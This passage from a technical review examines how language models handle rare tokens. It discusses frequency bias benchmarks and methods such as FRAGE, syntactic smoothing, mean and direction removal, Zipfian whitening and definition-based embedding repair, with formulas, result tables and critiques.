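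The models did worse where the answer depends on how a particular word is used. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" should score higher than "Splicers weren't flounced" because "flounce" takes no object. The models did as well or better on agreement, which is visible in the word endings.

Some of the decline comes from the test items. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs. For the contrasts on which models declined, the speakers could not decide on 15.6% of pairs with common words and 32.5% of pairs with very rare ones, often because they didn't know a word. On the same items, the models' accuracy fell by 6.7 points. It still fell by 4.2 points when White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three speakers chose the intended sentence.

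FreqBLiMP tests rare words, which tokenizers often split into several more common fragments, so its results are weak evidence about the output embeddings of rare tokens. Tests of prompt wording are also weak evidence, because the unusual words are in the input, where the output loss on those words has only an indirect effect. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had a model rephrase mathematics problems in more and less common words. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the problems with more common wording and 63.6% of those with less common wording, and two other models showed similar gaps.

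The pattern in FreqBLiMP also limits what changing the loss could achieve. If a verb appears in only a few training sentences, none of them may show whether it can be passive. Extra weight in the loss would make the model learn more from each of those sentences, but it cannot show the model a construction that none of them contains.

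## Regularising and repairing the embeddings of rare tokens

Other methods constrain the embeddings during training or alter them afterwards, instead of reweighting the loss. Most use only what the model learns from its training text. The two exceptions are syntactic smoothing, which also uses parts of speech, and definition-based embeddings, which also use a dictionary.

### Removing frequency information during training

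*FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that rare words have poor nearest neighbours. Those of "Peking" included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" and "China" were far away. This mismatch in meaning is a real problem. The paper also reports that more than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were rare, but this is less striking because it counts only the most frequent 20% of the vocabulary as popular and the other 80% as rare.

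Their method adds a discriminator, a small classifier that reads a word's embedding and estimates the probability f(w) that the word is rare. Its loss is

L_D = −(average of log(1 − f(w)) over popular words) − (average of log f(w) over rare words)

The discriminator learns to lower L_D, while the model and its embeddings learn to lower

L_task − λL_D, with λ = 0.1

so they do the original task while making rare and popular words hard to tell apart. (The paper prints L_D without the minus signs and with the two logarithms swapped, which would leave it without a lower bound.)

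For language modelling and translation, the discriminator is a logistic regression, f(w) = σ(a · w + b). At a = 0 and b = 0, it assigns every word a probability of 1/2, and the gradient of L_D with respect to a is half the difference between the mean popular embedding and the mean rare one. Since L_D is convex in a and b, the discriminator can do no better than this exactly when the two means coincide. In these tasks, the method therefore directly targets only the difference between the means, and not other differences such as how widely each group spreads.

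| Model and test | Measure | Standard | FRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, similarity of common words (WordSim-353) | Rank correlation × 100 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| Skip-gram, similarity of rare words (RW) | Rank correlation × 100 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| Recurrent network, Penn Treebank | Perplexity | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| Recurrent network, WikiText-2 | Perplexity | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| Base Transformer, English to German | BLEU | 27.30 | 28.36 |
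| Big Transformer, English to German | BLEU | 28.40 | 29.11 |

(Skip-gram is the version of Word2Vec that predicts a word's neighbours.)

The gain was about twice as large for rare words as for common ones. Perplexity also fell more on WikiText-2, which has more rare words than Penn Treebank, but Gong and colleagues don't break down perplexity or BLEU by frequency. The BLEU scores are close to those Gao and colleagues later reached with the cosine regulariser, which is unsurprising if both methods mainly remove a shared component.

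Two simpler remedies lowered the base model's translation score of 27.30 BLEU. Weighting the loss on each word by the inverse of its frequency gave 26.04, and a weight decay of 0.2 on the embeddings gave 26.76. The first result fits the earlier argument that inverse-frequency weights distort the probabilities.

### Controlling the singular values

*Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reparameterises the whole output matrix so that training steers its singular values towards a slowly decaying distribution. When embeddings lie in a very narrow cone, one singular value is much larger than the rest, so a slow decay counteracts this narrowing.

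However, shuffling the rows of a trained output matrix, so that "cat" gets the embedding of "Venezuela" and so on, makes the model's predictions useless without changing the singular values, the average cosine or the length of the mean. A more isotropic matrix therefore doesn't necessarily hold more information about any particular token. This objection applies to every method that aims at isotropy, and answering it requires testing what the model does with rare tokens.

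### Sharing each target with similar tokens

Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, change the training target so that rare tokens also learn from the contexts of similar tokens. They first tag every word in the training text with one of 12 parts of speech and count how often each token occurs under each tag. The similarity s(i, j) of two tokens is the cosine between their lists of 12 counts. When token j is the correct one, the target probabilities are

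t_j = 1 − α

t_i = α · exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(k, j)/τ) for every other token i

With τ = 0.025, a token of similarity 1 gets about 55 times the share of one with similarity 0.9.

The gradient on an output embedding becomes (p_v − t_v)h, so a rare verb now gets a small pull whenever another verb is the target. Suppose 1,000 equally similar verbs make up 15% of the text and α is 0.5. A verb that accounts for one token in 100,000 then has an average target probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁵, of which 94% comes from the contexts of other verbs. These contexts teach the model that the token is a verb but do little to distinguish it from other rare verbs. The average target is also eight times the token's real frequency, so the model learns to overestimate it. For this reason, α falls steadily to zero during training in some of the runs.

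Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured frequency bias with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each pair, they took the average log frequency of the tokens that differ and subtracted the ungrammatical sentence's value from the grammatical one's. "Grace's piano teachers are known" has a value of 8.35 and "Grace's piano teachers are replied" has a value of 6.20, so the difference is 2.15. The bias is the model's accuracy on the third of pairs with the highest differences minus its accuracy on the third with the lowest. A model unaffected by frequency would score about zero. Ordinary small transformers trained on the same data scored up to 13.7 percentage points.

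They trained an eight-layer encoder to predict masked tokens, using about 10 million tokens of text, much of it speech or material for children. They compared their method with plain label smoothing, which spreads probability α evenly over all other tokens.

| Training | α | Frequency bias | Anisotropy | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 9.8 | 51.3 | 71.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.2 | 5.5 | 40.2 | 73.2% |
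| Label smoothing | 0.5 | 2.7 | 40.3 | 73.0% |
| Syntactic smoothing | 0.2 | 2.9 | 39.7 | 73.2% |
| Syntactic smoothing | 0.5 | −0.2 | 33.8 | 72.1% |
| Syntactic smoothing | 0.2, falling to 0 | 7.4 | 39.9 | 71.9% |
| Syntactic smoothing | 0.5, falling to 0 | 5.7 | 34.5 | 72.3% |
| Syntactic smoothing | 0.8, falling to 0 | 5.2 | 31.0 | 72.2% |

(Anisotropy is the average cosine between hidden states, times 100, averaged over the layers.)

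At α = 0.5, syntactic smoothing removed the whole bias, but plain label smoothing removed 7.1 of the 10 points without using syntax. Syntactic smoothing lowered anisotropy further, but its BLiMP accuracy was 0.9 points lower. Accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, also fell from 69.6% with standard training to 67.2%.

Part of the drop in bias may come from the overestimation of rare tokens. Raising the probabilities of all rare tokens improves accuracy where the grammatical sentence has the rarer words and reduces it where the ungrammatical one does. The measured bias then shrinks even if the model has learned nothing more about any rare word. The small change in overall accuracy fits this explanation, but BLiMP scores for each third would be a better test.

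Diehl Martinez and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between anisotropy and frequency bias, using checkpoints from the second half of training. Among the seven smoothed models in the table, the correlation at the end of training is only about 0.16. The least anisotropic model has nearly twice the frequency bias of the model with plain label smoothing at α = 0.5, so low anisotropy does not reliably indicate low frequency bias.

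### Removing the mean and the leading directions

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, alter the embeddings after training:

1. Subtract the average of all the word vectors from each one.
2. Find the principal directions u_1, u_2, … of the centred vectors ṽ, in order of variance.
3. Replace each ṽ with ṽ − Σ_{i≤D} (u_i · ṽ)u_i, which removes its components along the first D directions.

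They recommend setting D to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, or about three for the usual 300. Noise reduction normally removes the weakest directions, but this method removes the strongest because a word's position along the first two depends noticeably on its frequency. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains that the dot product of two vectors is a sum over directions, so a direction that encodes frequency makes two rare words look similar by cosine whatever they mean.

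| Vectors | Isotropy, before and after | Common words (WordSim-353), before and after | Rare words (RW), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.7 → 0.95 | 68.3 → 69.1 | 53.7 → 54.3 |
| GloVe | 0.065 → 0.6 | 73.8 → 76.8 | 46.4 → 52.0 |

(GloVe is another older method for learning word vectors. Similarity scores are rank correlations with human ratings, times 100.)

Rare words gained more than common ones with GloVe but not with Word2Vec, whose vectors were far more isotropic at the start. GloVe's score on one other similarity test fell from 77.0 to 74.4. The benefits extended beyond cosine similarity, since text classifiers trained on the processed vectors did better in 34 of 40 comparisons and about equally well in the other six.

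### Weighting words by how often they occur

The average in the first step counts every word once, so it mostly reflects rare words. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) weights each word by its frequency instead. Suppose two common words, at (3, 1) and (3, −1), each make up 45% of a text, and eight rare words, four at (−1, 1) and four at (−1, −1), each make up 1.25%. Counting every word once puts the mean at (−0.2, 0), near the rare words, while weighting by frequency puts it at (2.6, 0), near the common ones.

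Whitening goes beyond centring by rescaling the vectors until their variance is the same in every direction. The frequency-weighted version is

μ = Σ_w p(w) w

w̃ = (w − μ) V Σ⁻¹

where p(w) is the word's frequency and w is a row vector. V and Σ come from the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of the matrix with rows √p(w) (w − μ). In the example, the two kinds of whitening have opposite effects:

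| | Common words | Rare words | Length, common | Length, rare | Cosine between rare words at different points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, ±1) | (−1, ±1) | 3.16 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Every word counted once | (2, ±1) | (−0.5, ±1) | 2.24 | 1.12 | −0.6 |
| Weighted by frequency | (0.33, ±1) | (−3, ±1) | 1.05 | 3.16 | 0.8 |

Weighting by frequency makes the vectors of rare words three times as long as those of common words. It also brings their directions closer together, so an average cosine over the vocabulary would indicate more anisotropy.

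Yokoi and colleagues tested the method by adding up each sentence's word vectors and comparing the cosines between these sums with human ratings of sentence similarity.

| Processing | GloVe | Word2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Centring, every word counted once | 45.2 | 55.9 |
| Centring, weighted by frequency | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| Whitening, every word counted once | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| Whitening, weighted by frequency | 66.9 | 66.5 |
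| Mu and Viswanath's method | 54.3 | 57.0 |

(Scores are rank correlations, times 100.)

The changed lengths probably explain much of the gain. Longer vectors contribute more to a sum, and an informative word such as "isotropy" should contribute more than "the". The cosine between two single words ignores length, and the advantage disappeared in that comparison. With GloVe on WordSim-353, ordinary whitening scored 82.3 and the weighted version 80.9, compared with 78.7 for the original vectors. Yokoi and colleagues don't report results for rare and frequent words separately.

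Their results also matter for how isotropy is measured. Across original and processed vectors, the average cosine had a rank correlation of only −0.07 with the sentence scores, while a frequency-weighted measure of isotropy had a correlation of 0.90. The second correlation is somewhat inflated, because the comparison includes vectors that the weighted whitening had made perfectly isotropic by that measure.

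Neither kind of whitening adds information, provided that no singular value is zero. If W holds a model's output embeddings as rows, replacing W with WA and each context feature h with A⁻¹h leaves every logit unchanged, for any invertible matrix A. Centring doesn't change the probabilities either. Whitening can therefore make cosines and sums more useful, but it would not improve rare-token predictions in a model that already makes the best use of its features. Whitening can also amplify noise, because it divides by singular values that may be very small. Yokoi and colleagues point out that the embeddings of rare words are often far from converged even after long training.

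### Rebuilding embeddings from definitions

A dictionary can supply information that the training text lacks. Zhang, Li and Okumura (2024), in *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, use about 1.46 million definitions, nearly all from Wiktionary, to rebuild the embeddings of rare tokens. They put a word and its definition into a prompt, corrupt some of the word's tokens, and train a copy of the language model to predict the missing embeddings. If s is the copy's last hidden state for a missing token v, the predicted embedding is

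ẽ(v) = Ws

where W is a learned matrix. Training lowers the average squared distance ‖e(v) − ẽ(v)‖² from the existing embedding e(v).

The predicted embedding can be better than the one it is meant to match, because most of the training examples come from tokens with good embeddings, and the random errors in a bad embedding can't be predicted from a definition. Before fine-tuning the model for a task, Zhang and colleagues replace the embeddings of the rarest tokens in the task's data. They replace each token at most once, so a fragment that belongs to several words gets its new embedding from the definition of only one of them.

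They compared this with removing the mean and the ten leading directions, which makes their experiment a fairly direct test of whether isotropy brings information. These are the results for BART-large, a model that reads a text with an encoder and writes with a decoder:

| | Original | Mean and directions removed | Rebuilt from definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropy, all tokens | 0.751 | 0.788 | 0.876 |
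| Isotropy, frequent tokens | 0.851 | 0.790 | 0.834 |
| Isotropy, rare tokens | 0.515 | 0.731 | 0.603 |
| Average score on GLUE (language understanding) | 90.3 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| ROUGE-L, four summarisation datasets | 37.97 | 37.99 | 38.17 |
| ROUGE-L, 65 summaries with many rare tokens | 32.19 | 32.33 | 33.44 |
| Recognising rare tokens as numbers or other words | 96.4% | 84.8% | 98.3% |

(ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary. The isotropy values for definitions are for a table in which they replaced every embedding they could.)

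Removing the directions made the rare embeddings most isotropic but hardly improved the summaries, and it lowered the GLUE average. Definitions raised the isotropy of rare tokens less but gave better results, especially where rare tokens appeared often. Replacing every possible embedding made BART's whole embedding table more isotropic than removing directions did, but in the versions used for GLUE, removing directions gave the highest isotropy on every dataset. The encoder-only RoBERTa-base followed the same pattern on GLUE, averaging 88.0 unmodified, 87.6 with directions removed and 88.3 with definitions. The last row of the table comes from a classifier that reads the fine-tuned model's last hidden states and sorts tokens into small numbers, large numbers and everything else. Its accuracy on 156 rare tokens fell by 11.6 points after the directions were removed, which suggests that they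 contained more than frequency information.

One weakness of the comparison is that removing directions from the input embeddings gives the rest of the network inputs it wasn't trained on, and this mismatch could cause some of the harm. Definitions also raised the correlation on the RW test of rare-word similarity by only 0.07 points for RoBERTa and 0.10 for BART, and the clearest improvement in summaries is based on 65 examples.

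The effect of removing shared directions did not last either, because later training created another shared component. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BART on summarisation after removing these directions, the embeddings of frequent tokens drifted away from the others, and after more updates the embeddings formed a narrow cone sorted by frequency. The embeddings of the original BART kept their shape during fine-tuning, as did those of the version rebuilt from definitions.

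The experiments on smoothing, whitening and definitions all used models with well under a billion parameters. For larger models, the closest evidence comes from Coupled Adam, which made the embeddings of models with up to 2.6 billion parameters much more isotropic without clearly lowering their loss. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether definitions help models that read only from left to right, as most current language models do. Their method fills gaps using the text on both sides, so left-to-right models would need a different way to predict the embeddings.
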